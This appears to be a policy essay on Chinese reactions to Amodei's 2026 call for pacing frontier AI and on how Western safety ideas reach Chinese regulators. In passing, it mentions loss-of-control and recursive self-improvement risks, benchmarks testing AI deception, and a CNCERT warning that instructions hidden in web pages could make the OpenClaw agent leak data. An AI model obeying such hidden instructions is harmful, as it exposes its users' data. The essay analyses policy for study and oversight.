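Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Another request concerned distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to ABC News. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many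 AI companies use the technique.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. On Sunday Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. The same day, *Global Times* published an editorial saying that the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", The Straits Times reported. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control, which suggests that the newspaper considers the risk real.

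On Monday a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei, Altman and Musk. The official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), records Guo's full three-sentence answer. Besides warning about fearmongering, he said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He did not name Amodei, mention chips or say whether AI might escape human control. The word "open" evidently matched that week's official message, since earlier in the briefing Guo had described Xi Jinping's proposal for an open-source AI initiative, made over the weekend at the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi.

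Some accounts make the official response sound harsher. Stan attributes it to the Commerce Ministry, which it quotes as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". This may be a mix-up, because the Commerce Ministry had been answering the distillation charge. The transcript and the Associated Press story, which ABC News carried, both name the Foreign Ministry.

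Scholars and analysts were blunter than Guo. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by admitting that slowing AI development worldwide requires China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over China. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who elsewhere argues that the two countries can work together on AI safety, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said a company whose product will supposedly decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and its valuation.

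Two days later, the paper's experts extended the accusation to the whole American debate. The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, had just said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that officials like Johnson and executives like Amodei both want to stop China from catching up. Ma expects no American company to slow down in practice: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

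### The containment argument

Most of these replies rely on the argument that Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and the plan for making AI safe includes denying them, so the plan's real purpose is to contain China.

The premise about chips is true, and Amodei doesn't hide it. He told CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic had already urged America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

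The plan is largely separate from chip export controls. The September summary of its three steps does not mention chips, and a company can admit evaluators whatever happens to exports. But a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also promises in the September essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and chip controls are one way to keep that promise.

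The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Amodei campaigned for export controls long before he proposed any slowdown, and if containing China were the only aim, controls without a slowdown would serve it better. Some Western critics attack the plan for this reason. Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Johnson's objection was much the same. Ma answers that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to hold China back. That may be right about their attitudes, but if calling for a slowdown and rejecting one both count as evidence of wanting to contain China, the theory doesn't explain why anyone chooses one over the other.

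It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the policy would hold China back, whatever Amodei's purpose. He wrote that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. A Chinese official can object to that without guessing at anyone's motives. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised a practical problem. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

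Xiang calls this a contradiction, but governments often negotiate with rivals they are also trying to outpace. The difficulty is what China would get in return. People interviewed in China for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* named export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies as their main grievance. The goodwill gesture they requested most was removing companies from the lists. If the United States keeps its export controls whatever China does, it cannot offer the concession China seems to want most.

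### If only one side slows down

Amodei's defenders can reply that a slowdown fails if a rival doesn't join it. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend an extra nine months making their models safe and still be in front. If they are only six months ahead, a Chinese company overtakes them in that time, perhaps without having done the same checks, and the world gets the dangerous system anyway. On this view, chip controls protect the lead that gives American companies time to be careful.

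The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This benchmark gap doesn't measure the lead in months, but it suggests there isn't much room for a long unilateral delay.

It is less certain whether controls would add to the lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China's ability to keep making near-frontier models depended on how many chips it could get. In January 2026, people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu seemed to agree, citing American controls as they warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst, however, suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia chips. Asia Society found that by the summer Chinese laboratories had adapted enough that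 the shortage was "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Several people there also argued that the restrictions can undermine safety.

An American lead also does not make China slow down. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that Washington must get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this requires persuading China that the danger is real, and his *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) lists a properly frightened China as one of the missing pieces. Chinese readers are unlikely to be frightened by a text that also asks Washington to hold their country back.

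The controls could even speed up China's AI development. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critique of one of Amodei's essays, faults him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. Amodei could answer that China is already racing and would not stop if the controls ended. That may be right, but it would still be a reason to ask what Beijing might accept in exchange for slowing down. Neither the September plan's supporters nor its Chinese critics have said much about this.

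Much of this depends on whether a lead of a few years would be decisive. Jeffrey Ding doubts it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He found similarly long timelines for more than ten other general-purpose technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States could let China keep pace at little risk while the two countries worked on safety. Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could make AI different, and a short lead might then matter enormously. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume in that case that the United States would still control the AI that gave it the lead.

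### A suspect motive and a real risk

Many Americans share the Chinese suspicion that calls to slow AI development are motivated by money. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power with Anthropic. The BBC reported the comment, and *Global Times* repeated it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

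None of this shows that the danger is invented. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Anthropic's financial interests can't settle whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Finding out requires studying what such agents can do.

The Chinese state press mostly questioned the motives behind calls to slow AI development rather than the risks themselves. Liu Shaoshan said that people should take long-term risks seriously. Chen (2026) argues in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that declaring a winner in the race would clearly not make shared AI risks any less real. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an "investigation", accuses the executives of wanting to keep their market dominance, but even it grants that legitimate safety concerns need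 global discussion. This suited Beijing, because calling the danger a hoax would have undercut its own plans for governing AI.

Online readers were less careful. After the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that Anthropic's permanent control of the best AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, Zhang found that most comments were supportive. One common view was that Amodei's talk of major risks was alarmist and worn out. Commenters who held it went from distrusting the motive to dismissing the risk, or at least came close.

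Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and opinion polls expecting to find a coordinated plot against China. They often get the interests right but miss how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. Events in September support this. Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Neither post seems likely to help sell shares. Commercial motives also explain the July letter rather poorly, although many of the 1,100 employees who signed it presumably own stock in their companies.

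Ma's prediction that nobody would really slow down has held up less well. By the end of November, both Amodei and Altman had said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, but Amodei also reported that evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, which should make such checks easier in time.

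### Why the January essay had an easier time

Chinese technology media covered Amodei's January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warmly, even though he called the Party a threat in it and asked for the same chip controls. The reception in September was colder, possibly because of differences in who replied, how likely Washington was to act on his demands, and how close the next summit was.

Much of the difference between the January and September responses comes from who replied. Technology editors handled the January essay and mostly left out the rivalry with China, while in September the state press quoted the passages on China first. The state press probably took an interest partly because the audience was so large. Coxon's post had 170 million views, by the count on X, and Shultz thinks *We Must Pace the Frontier* reached many more people than Amodei's earlier essays, which had circulated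 mostly among an insular crowd. Reuters also asked the Foreign Ministry to comment, so its spokesman had to say something.

The demands were new only in some details, so their content can't explain the change. It came at least partly because the demands now seemed more likely to become American policy. One executive had made them in January, but in September three of the most powerful men in American AI backed the essay, and federal agencies had just made the same complaint about distillation. Beijing therefore had better reason to treat the essay as a preview of American policy. Amodei had also tied the restrictions to a proposal for governing AI worldwide, where China wants a leading role.

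Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, with AI on the agenda. The meeting may explain the timing of the attacks, since a state newspaper can set out a position before talks without committing the government. It may also explain Guo's restraint. It doesn't explain the hostility, because state outlets had been hostile since June and Chinese experts still were in December, after the leaders had met.

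The most likely explanation is that the January essay looked like one man's opinion, while the September essay looked like a plan that Washington might adopt. This also fits 2023, when Chinese experts could support a pause that carried no penalty for China. But there are too few cases to be sure, and Chinese models improved so much between them that the stakes for Chinese companies also changed.

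### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held an AI governance forum in Hong Kong. By then Amodei had published his second essay, and Altman had published one too. In his essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

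*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the panellists' replies, as reported by the *South China Morning Post*. The "leaders" in the title are senior experts, not officials. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and argued that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy and not hold AI back over any single worry.

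Gao, a co-author of the 2021 paper that drew on Bostrom, would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Systems that rewrite their own goals are close to what worries Amodei. The category of systems that exceed their design limits could be very broad, because developers of large models regularly discover abilities they never designed. A regulator who took Gao literally could end up restricting most frontier models. But Gao rejects slowing AI progress in general, which Amodei's proposals include.

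Xue Lan, who moderated the session, raised a problem for any rule of this kind. Companies may not know in advance when a model is about to cross the limits set for it. If so, waiting for a system to rewrite its goals would be too late, and regulators would have to step in earlier to leave a margin for error. That is a large part of the case for pacing, though Xue is not reported to have endorsed pacing.

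Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and constant innovation. He also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Amodei's November essay similarly objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and insists that the risk depends on choices.

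Gong's comparison with aviation is weaker than it seems. Regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground the whole fleet after an accident, so market forces alone don't set the pace. The airline industry also made flying safe by learning from crashes, which was possible because each crash killed few people beyond those on board. Learning from accidents works for most AI failures, and Gong sensibly wants companies to be required to report incidents, but it would not work for a system that people could no longer switch off.

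The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and they saw room for American and Chinese cooperation on safety. Xinhua, the official news agency, covered the forum's opening speeches, including a remark that AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, but left out the dispute over pace.

Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each government must report to the other. Gao also favoured working with the Americans, but his stated reason was that cooperation would speed up AI progress, which would not reassure Amodei.

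## How ideas travel from readers to policymakers

Two of the speakers in Hong Kong have unusually good access to China's leaders. Gao Wen led the Politburo's first study session on AI, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, the country's cabinet. If a Western argument about AI ever leads to a Chinese rule, it will probably have reached policymakers through someone like Gao or Xue.

Duff thinks ideas already travel this way. In his AI Frontiers article he argues that Western safety authors have more effect on Chinese discussions than they may think. The argument needs three premises:

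- Chinese experts and journalists absorb foreign debates about AI.
- Some of these experts advise the state or draft rules for it.
- Their drafts carry the foreign ideas into policy.

All three conditions must hold for the same ideas. If a journalist in China summarises *AI 2027*, and a Chinese law professor who has never heard of it helps write a rule on deepfakes, neither of them has brought ideas from *AI 2027* into the rule.

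### Sheehan's account of policymaking

Duff cites Matt Sheehan's research on China's first AI rules as evidence that readers can reach regulators. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. In the second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine whether that change counts as a problem and which answers are unacceptable. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about solutions. In the fourth, the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had micromanaged the early AI rules, and could often trace their provisions to academics or think tanks.

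The CAC needs these outsiders because it knows a great deal about controlling online content and much less about AI. At an early meeting with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, CAC officials understood so little of the technology that the company's staff had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reports that the CAC and other regulators may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation. Most of them only comment, but officials ask a few to draft parts of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, other ministries, the public, and the ministries again. Any of these groups may get a provision changed.

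Sheehan traced particular provisions in the finished rules back to their sources. The clearest case concerns food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on Chinese sociologists, who had built on American work such as the anthropologist Nick Seaver's. Less than a year later, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused had led to these protections.

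In another case, regulators adopted a company's term. The technology firm Tencent hoped to make money from AI-generated media, and in May 2020 its research institute proposed calling the technology "deep synthesis" (深度合成) because "deepfake" sounded sinister. The phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the CAC published draft rules on "deep synthesis". Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent had lobbied for the term or officials had picked it up on their own.

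China requires companies to file details of their algorithms in a registry, an idea that may have come from abroad. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. But the Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. China also already kept registries of many other things, from websites to construction projects. New York's directory may have inspired the registry, or supporters may only have used it as a respectable precedent.

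There is better evidence that Chinese writers absorb foreign debates. Almost every early state media article about deepfakes cited American research. The first, in August 2018, covered a Pentagon project to detect fake videos.

These cases show that outsiders can shape Chinese rules, but they provide much less evidence about foreign outsiders and no direct evidence about catastrophic risk. The best-documented case involves Chinese journalists writing about Chinese workers. Because Sheehan's method starts from finished rules, it finds the ideas that succeeded and misses those that experts proposed but officials dropped.

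### From scientists to Party documents

On catastrophic risk, Sheehan gives a sequence of events but does not trace a specific provision to its source. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) dates the first public concern among elite Chinese scientists to about 2020. Gao and Huang Tiejun's paper, based partly on Bostrom's book, followed in 2021. That September, a science ministry committee chaired by Xue issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. These events had little effect at first, and the CAC's new rules were about online content.

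The subject became much more prominent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In October 2023 Xue and Andrew Yao joined Hinton and Bengio in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. It asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The same month, Xi introduced a governance initiative that repeated the committee's point about human control. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, and listed it near disaster relief and the control of biological hazards. Sheehan told China Media Project that official use of the phrase "AI safety" had begun to move closer to its Western meaning.

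Sheehan thinks the scientists' warnings mattered because senior academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States, where they compete with technology executives for attention. The order of events fits this explanation, but it fits almost as well with the simpler one that ChatGPT impressed the Party as it did everyone else. Official commentary on the 2024 decision was inconsistent. One explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

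Yao and Xue co-wrote the October 2023 paper, so by then they were contributing to this literature as well as reading it. That makes it harder to speak of Western influence on them at all.

### The carriers

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that mainly connects Chinese and foreign work on AI safety. It brings foreign ideas into China partly by holding meetings. In early 2026 it helped run a workshop in Munich on managing crises caused by advanced AI, with two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups from Oxford, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. That spring, Chinese media, including the business magazine *Caijing*, cited its work on the security of AI agents. But much of its published work carries ideas out of China. The newsletter explains Chinese policy to foreigners in English, so its success is not a good measure of how much Chinese officials have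 learned from abroad.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the first meeting, in October 2023, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed a statement that coordinated global action was critical to stop uncontrolled frontier AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement recommending red lines for AI developers. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. The dialogues have no official authority, but several participants advise the government. Xue signed two of the first three statements.

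Chinese experts also help to write the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia as a member of the writing group. China is also among the countries and organisations that nominated people to that edition's advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback and doesn't endorse policies, and the report doesn't recommend any, so a Chinese official can take part without accepting anyone's policy proposals. The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese company.

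Two research assistants at Fudan University, Liu and Yuan, introduced the 2026 International AI Safety Report to Chinese readers on WeChat within weeks of its publication. One question in the English notice of their article, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, is whether the world has become safer since the previous edition. Chinese scientists helped to prepare the report, so an official who distrusts Amodei may still read it.

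The Shanghai AI Laboratory combines technical research with policy work. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, it released a paper written with several policy advisers, with Xue as lead drafter. The paper argued that governments should treat the results of safety research as a public good, pay for them and share them widely. Zhou Bowen, in his first public appearance as the laboratory's director, joined Yao in calling for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Gao, however, told the same conference that AGI was a distant prospect.

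These people know Bengio and Russell personally and read research papers in English, so most of them probably did not get their ideas from WeChat articles. The case that Western safety ideas reach Chinese policymakers is therefore stronger than the case that any of Duff's four essays does.

### How a group of scholars built CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with Chinese delegates present. Some Chinese scholars soon wanted an institute in China too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstruct what happened next in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and documents.

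The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced publicly in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded to Max Tegmark's remarks by saying they would welcome one. Over the following months, rival groups set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and the operators of several websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng announced one safety network in June and showed the United Nations a slide about another in September.

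The contest ended in February 2025, when CnAISDA was launched at an event during the Paris AI summit. Its most prominent public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who runs Tsinghua's security centre. Other leading figures included Yao and Xue. All three have posts at Tsinghua, which also provides the association's address and telephone number.

CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is an industry ministry body with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry alongside the safety researchers.

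CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it can also advise the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Fu said it had government support but did not say from which part of the government.

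The association's founders adjusted the wording for different audiences. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. The English version of a document presented at the launch proposes setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The omission may only be loose translation. Both versions name catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders did not use those terms only for foreign readers.

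Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. They are clearly right about the institution's form, because its founders called it China's version of an AI safety institute and modelled it on those in Britain and the United States. But they copied the diplomatic part and left out the testing. The scholars and the government also seem to have had different goals. Several of the scholars had warned about catastrophe for years, while Singer and colleagues think the government backed them mostly to gain a place in global discussions.

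Singer and colleagues suggest that the group behind CnAISDA may also have influenced the Politburo's thinking. Two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for risk warning and emergency response systems. But DeepSeek's R1, released in January, may have done more to put AI on the Politburo's agenda.

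Influential scholars pass on only some of the ideas they hear. In her article about the launch, Fu called for the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks, but she disputed Bengio's warning about releasing powerful models openly, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it outright.

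CnAISDA may not remain China's main vehicle for work on AI safety abroad. In September 2025 the analyst who writes the Geopolitechs newsletter expected a new international AI organisation, launched by China, to replace it in that role.

### The TC260 working group

The standards committee TC260 affects Chinese practice more directly. On 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled the subject along with others such as quantum computing.

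Zhou Bowen chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from bodies with close ties to the state:

| Vice-chair | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team |
| Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and wanted to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. The group's tasks include proposing a system of AI safety standards, and AI Safety in China expects that the group may begin by revising the list of planned standards that TC260 published in January 2025.

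On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human companions
- agent safety
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and the protection of personal information.

The list omits loss of control and help with biological weapons. Agent safety is the closest item, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a small-scale case of what worries Western authors. The grading of applications could also cover frontier risk if the drafters chose to include it. But a cybersecurity committee would probably have written most of the list under any chairman, and the CAC was already concerned about companion apps.

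Zhou's appointment is therefore good evidence that someone who knows the frontier-risk literature now helps to draft Chinese standards, but not yet that the literature has changed them. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan described the Shanghai laboratory as one of China's more "safety-pilled" organisations and said that the group was beginning to understand these issues "underneath the surface".

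The appointment could matter a great deal later if WG9 writes a test for deception or loss of control, because regulators will know how to make companies take it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drew up its January 2025 list only four months after the governance framework it was meant to implement, and by that October some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force.

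### Three objections

One objection is that officials mostly ignore the debate. A Geopolitechs analyst wrote in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (September 2025) that academics still argue intensely about AI governance but seem to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". The analyst added that the government had become more cautious and that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI.

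The history of China's proposed AI law supports this. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft. Two groups of legal scholars then wrote their own drafts, and in spring 2026 both published proposals on extreme risks. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor for catastrophes that could result from loss of control or cascading failures. The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, wants emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable. These are probably the most direct attempts by Chinese scholars to write catastrophic risk into law. When the proposals were published, it was still unclear whether China would pass an AI law.

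The objection is weaker for non-binding documents. The same analyst notes that TC260 gathered input from across the AI community for its governance framework, and the framework's acknowledgments name leading laboratories, universities and companies. Experts apparently have more influence over what Chinese officials call a risk than over what those officials require companies to do about it.

Another objection is that domestic worries drive Chinese rules. The regulation on recommendation algorithms goes back to December 2016, when ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. *People's Daily* replied within days that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Critical articles followed, then summonses from regulators, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores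 to suspend downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Party identified the problem and chose its target without help from foreign theorists. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of all China's binding AI rules.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of mass unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party is also increasingly worried about the public's fear. Officials with limited time may well deal with unemployment before superintelligence, regardless of what their advisers have read about AI safety.

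Foreign ideas can still influence policies that begin with domestic concerns. The rules on delivery riders, for example, grew out of a Chinese grievance and borrowed from American scholarship secondhand. But domestic concerns do limit what an adviser can achieve. Someone who wants officials to take loss of control seriously will do better to present it as a threat to public order than as a theoretical problem about machine goals.

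The hardest objection to answer is that AI itself changed people's minds. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Chinese conversation had evolved "largely in response to the development of the technology", before mentioning the groups in China that had promoted the subject. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 then made AI-driven hacking hard to ignore.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, shows how quickly Chinese agencies can respond to a new AI risk. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the program's mascot is a lobster), which passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.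 TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely. These agencies did not need AI safety essays to recognise that an agent with access to people's files could be dangerous.

But regulators who respond to a new technology still have to decide what to look for. On 10 February CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, which added tests for self-awareness, deception and loss of control. OpenClaw's known faults were mostly ordinary security problems, which alone would not have led anyone to test for self-awareness. New capabilities probably explain why Chinese officials became interested when they did. Foreign ideas may explain some of what CAICT chose to test for, since Western safety writers have long worried about deception and loss of control, but its researchers could have thought of the same dangers themselves. CAICT's first results for 2026 covered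 agents that run on personal devices, and it had not said when it would publish results for the full set of frontier risks.

### Telling influence from parallel discovery

When a Chinese document says that a very capable machine might be hard to control, the idea may have come from Bostrom or from a Chinese scientist who had read Bostrom. It may also have no specific source, since Chinese researchers could have worked it out for themselves. Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish these possibilities.

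Citations are the simplest evidence of where an idea came from. The 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues cites Bostrom, so its idea of a treacherous turn clearly comes from him. Regulations and Party decisions rarely cite their sources, but the explanations that scholars publish alongside them can help a little. In an explanation of TC260's 2025 framework, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the framework had brought existential risks from AI "into policy considerations". His comment shows how an informed reader understood the text, but not what its drafters had been reading.

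Shared wording is good evidence that an idea has travelled when the phrase is unusual and has a known origin. "Deep synthesis" meets both conditions, because Tencent introduced it to policy debate on a known date and the CAC used it less than two years later, but anyone could have thought of "human control". A harder case is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). "Intelligence explosion" has been a standard term in Western safety writing for decades, and the argument about goals appears in the same books. But some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser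 "burst" of intelligence, and some may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

Timing can also help show influence. If officials respond only to events, their documents should list a danger only after some system has shown it. A document that lists the danger earlier, in the order and categories of a foreign report, would suggest that the report influenced it. Shared errors are even stronger evidence, as when Chinese bloggers gave *AI 2027* the same wrong page count.

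The most useful evidence would be testimony from drafters, like that of the advisers who told Sheehan about the *Renwu* article. Drafters can exaggerate their importance, and in the current political climate few would want to credit an American executive with a Chinese rule. Their testimony would be more convincing if researchers asked about rejected proposals as well as successful ones, and checked the answers against early drafts.

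Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control showed about official thinking. They told him that safety was on the agenda, but that "we don't know what we think about it".

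## What China's own policy documents say

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, the same day that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman warned against fearmongering over AI. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and that people should be alert to the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed human control. The framework can hardly have been a reply to Amodei's September essay, because it is a bilingual document of about 130 pages and came out only two days after the essay.

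Amodei could have written much the same sentence. But a Chinese company that ignores it breaks no rule, because the framework is guidance.

### How binding each kind of text is

Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, but they do not necessarily impose strict requirements. In October 2025 legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), the article gives AI developers no new duties.

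Companies' duties come mostly from regulations, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the ministries issue under existing laws and can enforce with penalties. Standards supply the technical detail. Many are voluntary, but they are hard to ignore when a regulator uses them to decide which services may launch.

A framework is even less binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state television programme *News 1+1* that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. So a company might follow it to avoid trouble with regulators or to win customers' trust.

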